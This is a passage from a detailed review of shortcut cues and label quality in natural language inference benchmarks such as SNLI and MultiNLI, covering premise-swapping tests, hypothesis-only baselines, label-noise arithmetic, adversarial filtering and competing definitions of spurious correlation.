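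|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 100.0 | 99.8 | 64.3 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.8 | 99.5 | 73.4 | 86.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 100.0 | 99.4 | 68.6 | 91.3 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 99.9 | 99.5 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| T5-1.1-base | – | – | 46.9 | 60.9 |

Across all the models, 97% to 100% of answers changed on RTE, but only 46.9% to 81.8% changed on MultiNLI. The lowest MultiNLI figure was for T5-1.1-base, which had barely learned the task. The next lowest was 64.3%.

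Elazar and colleagues conclude that full models may rely on the hypothesis alone, to a degree that depends on the dataset. This fits the 2018 view in one respect, since MultiNLI also has the strongest cues of the three datasets. The best hypothesis-only model beat the most-frequent-label baseline by 26 points on MultiNLI, compared with about 10 on RTE and 7 on WANLI.

The pattern doesn't hold for other tasks, though. On three datasets of questions about a passage, models that saw only the question beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet the full models changed their answers over 95% of the time when given a mismatched input. So even when a dataset is easy to solve from part of the input, full models can still use the rest.

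Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3, prompted rather than fine-tuned. With no examples in the prompt, it changed 92.9% of its non-neutral answers on MultiNLI. This fell to 66.0% with one set of three examples, one per label, and to 62.0% with three sets. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4% over the same range. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised labels from the benchmark, but that would not explain why the examples made such a difference, since it would have memorised the labels before it saw the prompt. High accuracy also does not require a low CAT score, since Flan-T5-XL, prompted without examples, was 89.5% accurate on MultiNLI and changed 98.9% of its answers.

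### Why the two tests give different results

Srikanth and Rudinger's premises are about the same scene as the hypothesis, while CAT's are usually about something else. Because crowd workers wrote every hypothesis for a particular premise, a model trained on MultiNLI has seen hardly any unrelated pairs. A random premise is therefore also unfamiliar input, though less so than a missing one. The model may rely on cues when the premise is irrelevant but still use the premise when it is relevant. Adding random pairs to the training data raised T5-large's CAT score from 71.5% to 99.7%, which fits this explanation.

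It is also debatable whether an unrelated pair should be neutral. When Bowman and colleagues designed SNLI, they noted that if both sentences have to describe the same event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today." They found this counterintuitive, but it follows from the same convention that makes the two boat sentences a contradiction. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 random SNLI pairs by hand and found that only 70% were neutral, so they left SNLI out of the study. One pair described a man pointing at a chalkboard and a person in a hat walking over rough terrain. They labelled it a contradiction because both sentences seem to be about the same person.

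They found no such problem in the 50 MultiNLI pairs they checked. But a fine-tuned model learns its labels from the training data, and the instructions to MultiNLI's writers could be read as allowing a contradiction to describe a different event. For non-fiction premises, Williams and colleagues asked for a sentence that is "definitely incorrect about the situation or event in the line". A model trained on pairs written with that reading could learn to label a sentence about another event a contradiction. It would then keep answering "contradiction" after a random swap even if it had compared the two sentences.

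This could have a large effect on the scores. If half of a model's non-neutral answers are contradictions, and it keeps all of those but changes every entailment, its CAT score will be 50%. All the fine-tuned models except T5-1.1-base scored higher than that on MultiNLI. Elazar and colleagues give one score for both labels together, so we can't tell how many of the unchanged answers were contradictions. The problem doesn't arise on RTE, because an unrelated hypothesis is not entailed. The WANLI results are harder to explain this way, since WANLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI and the models still changed nearly all their answers.

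The two studies also share no NLI dataset except the SNLI-based material that Elazar and colleagues excluded. CAT leaves out every item that a model labels neutral, and neutral is the label RoBERTa had the most trouble with in the hand-edited set. A model could therefore score high on CAT while relying heavily on cues to predict neutral.

Srikanth and Rudinger's test better shows how models answer when a cue and a relevant premise conflict. CAT covers far more models, but its MultiNLI scores reflect both reliance on cues and how models treat unrelated sentences, so the share of answers that didn't change (18% to 53%) doesn't measure how often models answered without using the premise.

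### Using the premise without drawing an inference

A model may use the premise without comparing what the two sentences mean. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could get a nearly perfect CAT score just by checking whether the sentences share words, because randomly paired sentences rarely do.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* how a cue can be spread over both sentences. To make an artificial version of SNLI, they added one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis. For example, A with B meant entailment, and A with F meant contradiction. Each letter occurred equally often with all three labels. A model therefore needs to see both sentences to use the code, but it can then label every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

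Feng and colleagues found something similar in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only BERT model was 70.1% accurate. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, a net gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of those items, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." With the noun, the model correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because children facing a camera in photo captions are usually smiling.

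This weakens one of Srikanth and Rudinger's controls. Their bag-of-words model adds up the evidence from each word or phrase separately, so it can't learn that "camera" matters only in combination with "crying". Its low scores rule out simple giveaways in the rewritten premises, but not such combinations. These combinations seem unlikely to explain the correct answer about the ox in the Sahara, but they may explain some of the others. Srikanth and Rudinger claim only that models use the whole input, which is a *necessary* condition for inference, and they don't try to say what would be sufficient.

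### The same question about multiple-choice tests

Language models can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question, which raises the same problem. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, looked for pairs of existing questions that could share the same two answer options but had different correct answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the question can't do better than chance on such pairs.

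Balepur and Rudinger tested twelve language models on 820 of these questions and compared the models' ranking with their ranking on the original benchmark. The two rankings were very similar (Kendall's tau of about 0.9). They conclude that the models don't owe their high ranks to the answer options alone. That is reasonable, but the abstract's broader statement that the models show no reliance on such shortcuts doesn't follow, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model relied on the options to the same extent.

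A model can choose the right option without seeing the question and without relying on a shallow cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines the written reasoning of twelve models that had to answer from the options alone. Some of the reasoning is shallow, as when a model picks the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. In other cases the models recall relevant facts or rule options out.

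### Bowman on underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that researchers in language processing had become too ready to report that models fail. Bowman uses *underclaiming* for claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are. He led the work on SNLI and is himself one of the critics, as a co-author of the 2018 paper by Gururangan and colleagues. He considers hype a real problem too, but he worries that exaggerated reports of failure make researchers less credible when they warn about actual harms, such as biased systems, and make it harder to prepare for more capable systems.

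Bowman criticises researchers for citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 study of distracting sentences in reading-comprehension passages. The best model in that study scored 39 on the harder version of their test, while XLNet-Base, from 2019, scored 69. Even after that, papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also looked at ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019.

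This criticism applies to how people cite the Easy-Hard gap. DAM, ESIM and DIIN predate BERT, and by 2020 RoBERTa was 10 points more accurate than the best of them on the SNLI Hard subset. The RoBERTa and GPT-3 results in the premise-swapping experiments are now old too, so the same caution applies to them.

A second habit is to treat arguments about "understanding" as findings about behaviour. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, in the sense of a relation between language and the world. Bowman quotes a later paper that cites them for the claim that fine-tuned models are simply better at exploiting "biased patterns". Bender and Koller's argument doesn't imply this, and only experiments can show whether a model follows cues.

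Third, Bowman criticizes the use of absolute scores on test sets built from a model's own failures, calling such scores "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If researchers keep only the items that a model gets wrong, that model will score 0% on them however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. A careful person could also score 0% on a set built from the items where that person disagreed with the majority label.

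Hard subsets are only partly like this. Their items are the ones a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, not the ones DAM, ESIM or DIIN got wrong, so the selection did not guarantee that the full models would fail. In a footnote, Bowman discusses a closer match, datasets that researchers filter with weak models. He writes that this mostly avoids the 0% problem but can still distort absolute scores by any amount, in a way unrelated to the skill the dataset is supposed to test. By that standard, DAM's 69.4% on Hard items does not estimate how well it would do on NLI without cues.

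Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was set up to trick it or a model like it. Gururangan and colleagues did most of this in 2018 by naming three of the strongest models of the time and explaining how they chose the Hard items. A later paper that cites their result as evidence that "neural models" rely on cues, without naming the models or describing the split, would leave out all three pieces of information.

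## The case that hard items are harder or mislabelled for any reader

A hypothesis-only classifier may get an item wrong for reasons other than a misleading cue. The official label may be a mistake, competent readers may disagree about it, or the inference may be difficult. If items like these are more common in the Hard subset, both a careful person and a model that used no shortcuts would be less accurate there.

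This explanation can hold even if cues exist. It requires only that selecting the items a classifier gets wrong also selects items that are mislabelled or hard for any reader. How much of the Easy-Hard gap it explains depends on how many labels are wrong or disputed and how strongly the split concentrates them in the Hard subset.

### How label errors collect in the Hard subset

*Label noise* means test items whose official label is wrong. We can calculate its effect on the two subsets if we assume that errors occur at random and that a wrong label is equally likely to be either of the two incorrect ones. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels and $a$ the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy against the *correct* labels. The classifier matches the official label if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. On SNLI it matched 67% of the official labels, so

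$$0.67 = (1-e)\,a + e\,\frac{1-a}{2}$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, $a$ is 0.697. In a test set of 100,000 items, 5,000 have a wrong label. The classifier answers 30.3% of these incorrectly, and half of those answers match the wrong label, which puts 757 mislabelled items in the Easy subset. That is 1.1% of the 67,000 Easy items. The other 4,243 mislabelled items make up 12.9% of the 33,000 Hard items.

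A perfect reasoner loses marks on all the mislabelled items and no others. The table gives its scores for three rates of mislabelling.

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Wrong in Easy | Wrong in Hard | Perfect reasoner on Easy | Perfect reasoner on Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 12.9% | 98.9% | 87.1% | 11.7 |
| 6.9% | 1.5% | 17.9% | 98.5% | 82.1% | 16.4 |
| 10% | 2.0% | 26.2% | 98.0% | 73.8% | 24.2 |

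If 10% of the labels were wrong, label noise alone would produce a larger gap than any of the three 2018 models had on SNLI (21 to 23 points). But the real rate of random errors must be lower, because no model can predict them and a 10% rate would cap overall accuracy at about 90%. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, fine-tuned 18 pretrained models on SNLI, and 12 of them scored above 90% on the validation set. The best scored 93.1%, so random errors can affect at most about 6.9% of the labels.

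The gap is somewhat smaller for a model that makes mistakes of its own. With 5% label errors, a model with DAM's overall accuracy that was equally good at inference on both subsets would have a gap of about 10 points, compared with DAM's actual gap of 23.

The assumption that errors are random is also doubtful. Each SNLI label had to win at least three of five votes, so most careless slips won't have survived. The remaining errors are ones that several people shared. One of the five votes came from the person who wrote the hypothesis to fit a label. If that person tried to write a contradiction but produced something strictly neutral, the hypothesis may still contain the usual contradiction cues. The cues then match the wrong label, and the item is Easy. Errors of this kind would make mislabelled items less concentrated in the Hard subset than the calculation suggests.

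### A hand check of 527 items

Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, checked the labels of 527 random SNLI test items, including 176 from Gururangan and colleagues' Hard subset. At least two people judged each item, and they settled disagreements by going back to the five original labels. For example, they rejected the label "entailment" for the premise "A white greyhound dog wearing a muzzle runs around a track" and the hypothesis "The dog is racing other dogs".

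The researchers were studying whether a model does better when it also gets the photo that the premise describes, so they also recorded labels that are correct for the two sentences but wrong once the reader sees the photo.

| Labels judged wrong | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sentences, all items | 7% | 2% | 16% |
| From the sentences, Hard items | 6% | 1% | 10% |
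| Only with the photo, all items | 1% | 31% | 1% |
| Only with the photo, Hard items | <1% | 20% | 1% |

The paper's table and text disagree about whether wrong labels are more common among the Hard items than in the whole sample. The table shows that they are not. For example, the labels of 20% of Hard neutral items become wrong when the photo is added, compared with 31% of all neutral items. But according to the text, such labels are significantly more common among the Hard items.

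The denominators probably explain this. The percentages for Hard items can't be shares of the Hard items with each label. Only 56 Hard items in the sample are entailments, so one wrong label would be nearly 2%, three would be 5% and four would be 7%, which rules out both "<1%" and "6%". The percentages could be shares of all 176 Hard items, but then the corresponding figures for the whole sample would mean that a quarter of SNLI's labels are wrong, which is hard to believe when models reach 93% accuracy.

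The figures do make sense as shares of *all* the sampled items with each label (185 entailments, 171 neutral items and 171 contradictions). On that reading, about 30 of the 176 Hard labels (17%) are wrong, compared with about 14 of the 351 Easy ones (4%). The statement about photos is also true, because the photo changes the label of about 34 of the 58 Hard neutral items but only about 19 of the 113 Easy ones. Vu and colleagues don't give their denominators, so the 17% and 4% are inferences from their figures.

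A second check in the same paper supports this reading. Two of its authors reviewed 207 Hard items that their text-only model had labelled correctly and their model with photos had not. They judged 12.6% of the official labels wrong, including 23% of the contradictions, 16% of the entailments and 1% of the neutral labels. These rates are much closer to the corrected figures for the Hard items in the first sample (about 27%, 20% and 2 to 3%) than to the 10%, 6% and 1% in the table, though the 207 items are not a random sample.

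The second check also shows that models can reproduce wrong labels, since the text-only model had matched the official label on all of these items. Some of the "wrong" contradictions may follow SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, which a model can learn from the training data.

If 17% of the Hard items and 4% of the Easy ones are mislabelled, a perfect reasoner would score about 83% on the Hard items and 96% on the Easy ones. That 13-point gap is more than half the gap in the 2018 models' scores.

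But label errors can't explain the drop on neutral items. Vu and colleagues' text-only model was BiMPM, another network that matches words between the two sentences. The table compares its accuracy on the full test set and the Hard subset.

| BiMPM accuracy (%) | Full test set | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.0 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Contradiction | 86.3 | 77.6 | 8.6 |
| Neutral | 82.8 | 59.4 | 23.4 |

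Accuracy drops by far the most on neutral items, where wrong labels are rarest under either interpretation of the hand check. The typical cues for neutral are purposes, causes and feelings, which a photo often can't confirm. Hard neutral hypotheses mostly lack those cues and may instead add visible details, which would explain why so many of them can be judged true or false from the photo. BiMPM may have labelled them incorrectly because the usual cue was missing, or because a plausible visible detail is harder to distinguish from an entailment.

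### Disputed labels

*Label variation* is disagreement between competent annotators, none of whom is mistaken. Five votes are too few to distinguish it from label noise, because a three-to-two split could mean that two annotators were careless or that the question has no single answer.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, therefore built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets. They chose items on which only three of the original five people had agreed. Workers first had to pass a test on clear-cut items, and the researchers mixed more such items into the work at random so that they could block anyone who got careless.

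In one item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral, which is label variation. In another, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five people had chosen entailment, but 93 of the new 100 chose neutral, so the official label looks plainly wrong.

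The most common label changed for 25% of the relabelled SNLI items and 32% of the relabelled MultiNLI items. Those are 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, so 5% is a reasonable guess for the noise calculation. This check is rough because people were nearly evenly split on some of the changed items, and because Nie and colleagues didn't relabel items on which four or five people had agreed.

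Models do worse on the items that people disagree about. Nie and colleagues sorted the relabelled items by how much the 100 people agreed, and model accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. They also had a separate group of 100 people label 200 items sampled from each dataset, and scored that group's majority answers the same way they scored the models.

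| Accuracy on low-agreement items (%) | SNLI, old labels | SNLI, new labels | MultiNLI, old labels | MultiNLI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Majority of 100 other people | 77.5 | 94 | 66 | 86 |

When scored against the old labels, RoBERTa does about as well as people, which supports the idea that anyone would do badly on such items. But against the better labels, people are 15 points ahead on SNLI and 22 points ahead on MultiNLI. So bad labels don't explain all of RoBERTa's errors on these items, and they made the gap between RoBERTa and people look smaller than it was. The majority of 100 people is a demanding standard, though, and a single person would score lower.

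Annotators disagree about most of the items that every model gets wrong. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) tested fine-tuned models ranging from BERT to DeBERTa on about 9,900 SNLI and MultiNLI items. All the models got the same 30 items wrong, 16 of them from SNLI, and 66% of the 30 had high label variation. One premise describes a man and a lady signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel". Three of five people called it an entailment, since people usually sign books they wrote, but nothing in the premise supports "latest".

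Sixteen items are 0.7% of the SNLI items in that study, far below 5%. The share of bad labels could be higher than 0.7%, because with many models in the comparison, there is a good chance that at least one will match a wrong label, either by mistake or because it has learned the annotators' habits.

### Difficult inferences

An item can also be difficult even though its label is right. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, measured difficulty from human answers alone, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. About 1,000 people had labelled 180 SNLI pairs. The method estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each person and three properties of each item, and gives the probability that person $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

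$$p_{ij} = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates able people from less able ones. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between $c_i$ and 1.

Lalor and colleagues then trained three neural networks on training sets of 100 to 500,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on the same 180 items. At every training size, the networks were more likely to be right on items that were easy for people. Adding training data also helped more on easy items than on difficult ones. The networks had no access to the difficulty estimates, so people and networks must have had trouble with some of the same items.

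But the method counts an answer as correct if it matches the official label, so an item with a bad or disputed label looks difficult too. One of the paper's examples, a contradiction of above-average difficulty, pairs "Nine men wearing tuxedos sing" with "Nine women wearing dresses sing". Judging this pair takes little reasoning, but people probably disagreed about whether the two sentences have to be about the same singers.

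Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, found more evidence that difficulty in SNLI comes from judgement calls rather than complicated language. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on SNLI, tracked each model's performance on 3,647 items during training, and compared it with properties of the items. When annotators disagreed more about an item, the models tended to have lower confidence in the correct label and higher loss. Sentence length, rare words, grammatical complexity and readability had almost no relation to either. Together, these language measures explained less than 10% of the variation in how difficult the items were for the models.

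The Hard items don't seem to need different or more advanced inferences either. Vu and colleagues tagged the items in their sample by kind of inference. The hypothesis adds information in 32% of all items and 32% of the Hard ones, world knowledge is needed in 18% and 19% respectively, and the two sentences describe incompatible actions in 19% and 18%. The tags are broad, though, so they could miss differences within a category.

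### What a stronger filter selects

The best evidence that selecting items by model error also selects disputed items comes from *adversarial filtering*, in which researchers use a model to remove easy items from a dataset. Phang and colleagues studied an algorithm called AFLite, which they adapted to filter a validation set without training on it.

1. Fine-tune a filtering model on 10% of the training data, and use it to turn every item, premise and hypothesis together, into a list of numbers.
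2. Train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the remaining training data.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of the classifiers' predictions for it that match the official label.
4. Remove the items whose score is above a threshold.
5. Repeat with the items that are left, until a round removes very few.

They used each of the 18 models as the filter and then tested all 18 on the remaining items. Most score between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa.

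When AFLite used a stronger model to filter the items, the original annotators had agreed less on those that remained. The items it removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model was used. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They also found that the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and almost every model fell several places when the filter was built on that same pretrained model.

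These results may not apply to a split by a hypothesis-only classifier, which is a much weaker filter. In the noise calculation, with 5% random errors, a filter that matched 93% of the official labels would leave a set in which 71% of the labels were wrong, compared with 12.9% for the hypothesis-only classifier. Because that classifier never sees the premise, it also can't detect that a pair of sentences is ambiguous unless the hypothesis itself is vague.

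### How people do on filtered items

If Hard items are harder for any reader, people should do worse on them too. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested this for AFLite. They filtered SNLI with three different models, trained RoBERTa on the remaining training items, and compared it with people on the remaining development items.

| Filtering model | People (%) | RoBERTa (%) | RoBERTa, hypothesis only (%) |
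|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 92.6 | 72.0 |
| ESIM | 82.3 | 78.9 | 53.6 |
| BERT | 80.3 | 71.4 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa | 77.8 | 62.6 | 48.5 |

With the strongest filter, human accuracy fell by 10 points and RoBERTa's by 30. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the filtered data are somewhat harder for people, but much less so than for any model. The items are therefore harder for everyone, but RoBERTa also has a problem that people don't.

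The comparison makes people look steadier than they are. Le Bras and colleagues calculated the human score from the five original labels, presumably as the share that match the gold label. At least three of the five always match, so the score can't fall below 60%. The human drop from 88.1% to 77.8% is more than a third of the largest possible drop. RoBERTa also had less training data, since the strongest filter left 92,000 of the 550,000 items. This matters less, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on unfiltered items after training on a random sample of that size.

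The five individual labels are public for the SNLI test items too, so the same comparison is possible for the Easy and Hard subsets. The noise calculation suggests that human accuracy should drop less on the Hard subset than it does under the strongest AFLite filter.

### A hard set with weaker cues

Another way to test the explanation is to look for an accuracy drop that cues in the hypothesis can't explain. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) seem to have found one with *SEA-NLI*, a benchmark about Southeast Asian culture with 1,443 "normal" and 717 "hard" items in English and eight regional languages. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences, and native speakers corrected them. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. This is a contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

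Averaged over 17 models, F1 scores were 11.6 points lower on the hard items in the regional languages and 13.2 points lower in English. F1 combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Chomphooyod and colleagues also tested two models with the hypothesis alone. Given both sentences, each model scored about 10 points lower on the hard items than on the normal ones. Given only the hypothesis, they scored between 21 and 29, below the 33 expected from random guessing. The models therefore appear to show a gap of about 10 points even without usable cues in the hypothesis.

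Chomphooyod and colleagues, however, use "hard" differently, for items that GPT-5.2 had to rewrite, in up to four rounds, until two filters both got them wrong. One filter was a simple classifier based on the words of the two sentences, and the other was a version of DeBERTa already trained for NLI. This is adversarial filtering, so the drop is evidence about items that defeat a full model, not about a hypothesis-only split.

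The hypothesis-only check is also weak. The two models were only prompted, so they couldn't learn from training examples which words go with which label in this dataset. Without a premise, "neutral" is a sensible answer for almost any hypothesis, and a model that always gave it would get an F1 of about 17 on a balanced test. Scores below 33 may therefore reflect frequent "neutral" answers and don't prove that the hypotheses contain no cues.

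Chomphooyod and colleagues found a cue in the length of the hypothesis. A rule based only on length, which labels the longest hypotheses entailment and the shortest neutral, scored 54 on the hard items and 39 on the normal ones. They attribute this to the larger share of entailments in the hard set. A classifier trained on the hypotheses could learn both regularities.

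## Whether following a cue and drawing an inference are opposites

For many items, following a cue is hard to separate from drawing an inference, though the arguments so far mostly treat a model's answer as the product of one or the other. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Easy items contain real inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal", and that artifacts don't make any single item incorrect. The problem is the mix of items, which over-represents certain phrasings for each label.

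The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." The word "animals" is a cue for entailment, but it is also part of a valid inference from "dogs" to "animals". A model that answers "entailment" whenever it sees "animals", ignoring "dogs", gives the same answer as a model that looks for an animal in the premise.

A model can also do both at once. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label $y$ given premise $p$ and hypothesis $h$ is

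$$P(y \mid p,h) \;\propto\; P(y \mid h)\,P(p \mid y,h)$$

A hypothesis-only classifier estimates the first factor, and the second is how well the premise fits the label. Suppose the hypothesis alone makes contradiction 80% likely and entailment 10% likely. If the premise favours entailment over contradiction by 20 to 1, entailment is more likely overall, by 200 to 80. If the premise favours it by only 5 to 1, contradiction is more likely, by 80 to 50. The model compares the sentences in both cases, and the cue changes the answer only where the comparison is less clear. Such a model could have an Easy-Hard gap without ignoring the premise.

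### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers usually call the correlation between a cue and a label *spurious*. In statistics, the word means that the correlation isn't causal and comes from chance or from a third factor that affects both variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely use it that way. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. They also classified the papers by their objections to such correlations. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation fails on new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that a person wouldn't use it, with some papers counted more than once.

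Only some of these objections apply to the link between negation and contradiction. Negation is plainly relevant to whether two sentences conflict, and people pay attention to it. But according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the correlation occurs in crowdsourced data and not in text people write under more natural conditions.

Three formal accounts make the disagreement more precise, and a MultiNLI item shows where they differ. The premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", and the label is contradiction.

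### One "not" under three definitions

The strictest account comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should predict the label, because the context can always change what the word contributes. They call a task a *competency problem* if

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

for every label $y$ and every feature $x_i$, where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. In NLI, a third of the items containing any given word should have each label, and any departure from a third is spurious. Since 48% of the MultiNLI development pairs with a negation are contradictions, negation fails the test.

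To find such departures in SNLI, they computed

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,/\,n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of a word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label. A word that occurs 10,000 times with a share of 36% has a $z$ of 5.7, while one that occurs 20 times with a share of 50% has a $z$ of only 1.6. After correction for testing 28,000 words, the threshold is about 5. The test therefore catches common words with slight leanings, such as "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" for entailment.

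Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data doesn't reduce bias. In a simple model with two labels, writers discard a fraction $r$ of the sentences in which a word appears with one of the labels. Among the remaining sentences with that word, the other label's share rises from a half to $1/(2-r)$. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so more data from the same writers only makes the bias easier to detect.

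Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that this account runs together. A feature is *uninformative* if the label is equally likely whatever value the feature takes:

$$P(Y \mid X_i = x) = P(Y \mid X_i = x')$$

The label is *counterfactually invariant* to the feature if changing the feature, with the rest of the text held fixed, never changes the label:

$$Y(X_i := x) = Y(X_i := x')$$

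A word can predict a label without affecting it, and the reverse is also possible. If reviewers tend to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment. Now suppose "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Half the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, so "wasn't" alone doesn't predict sentiment, but changing it to "was" reverses the sentiment of each sentence.

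Eisenstein recommends removing correlations where a feature is informative about the label but changing the feature doesn't change the label, as with "pizza". This doesn't apply to the "not" in the MultiNLI item, because the contradiction disappears without it. Eisenstein also notes that neither property gives a reason to treat negation differently from an adjective like "delicious", although the negation cue did much to start this field of research. Researchers can only determine which correlations are a threat by using knowledge of the language and the task.

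Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an item with the feature and the label would lose the label if another word that fits replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an item with neither would gain the label if it gained the feature:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(L_{\text{without}} \neq y \mid F,\; L = y,\; c\big)$$

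$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(L_{\text{with}} = y \mid \text{not } F,\; L \neq y,\; c\big)$$

Here $L$ is the item's label, $F$ means the item has the feature, and $c$ is the rest of the text. $L_{\text{without}}$ and $L_{\text{with}}$ are the labels the item would have without and with the feature. The director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" has a low PN and a low PS for positive sentiment, so it is irrelevant. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" has a high PN, since replacing it with "also" removes the contradiction, so a model should rely on it, but not on it alone.

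Joshi and colleagues count every feature with a PS below 1 as spurious to some degree, and they admit that this may cover every feature in language. They put negation among the features with a low PS. Negating an entailed hypothesis normally produces a contradiction, while negating a neutral one leaves it neutral, so a PS of around a half seems more likely, though that is still far from sufficient.

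| Account | What it asks about "not" in the item | Answer | Is "not" spurious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Does negation predict a label by itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Eisenstein | Would the label survive a change to the word? | No | Not in the causal sense |
| Joshi and colleagues | Is the word necessary, and is it sufficient? | Necessary but not sufficient | Yes, but a model needs it |

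The answers can change with the item. In another of their examples, the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" The word "angrily" makes this a contradiction, so a model that answered "contradiction" because of the "not" would be right by luck.

An experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that the distinction matters in practice. They compared word overlap between the two sentences, which is often necessary for entailment, with an irrelevant "!!" that they added to some hypotheses. They trained RoBERTa on data in which neither feature predicted the label, then erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing "!!" made little difference, but erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the kind of item it affected most. Removing every feature called "spurious" can therefore damage the model's inference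 too.

All three accounts describe the task or the data, but a model may not rely on a correlation it was trained on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for this reliance separately. They had a language model rewrite items to remove a cue while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier became less confident in the label associated with the cue. Rewriting suits a necessary word like "not" better than deletion, because deleting "not" *should* change the answer. BERT relied on contradiction cues that RoBERTa did not rely on, although both were fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

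### The dispute over balanced data

If cues are a fault in the mix of items, the obvious remedy is to change the mix. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels. Deleting the Easy items doesn't work because, as they note, removing every contradiction with "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, creating a new cue.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing a dataset can't remove every spurious correlation. Its example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so the set meets the standard of a competency problem. But a model can still memorise the four word pairs, and then may call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

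Balancing pairs of words as well can remove what a model needs to learn. In the logical function XOR, the label is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the pair determines the label but neither input predicts it alone. If each pair occurs equally often with both labels, there is nothing left to learn. Entailment has the same structure. "Dogs" in the premise with "animals" in the hypothesis predicts a label, and so does "camera" with "crying". Label counts can't show that the first pair is predictive because of what the words mean, while the second is predictive because of what photographers tend to photograph.

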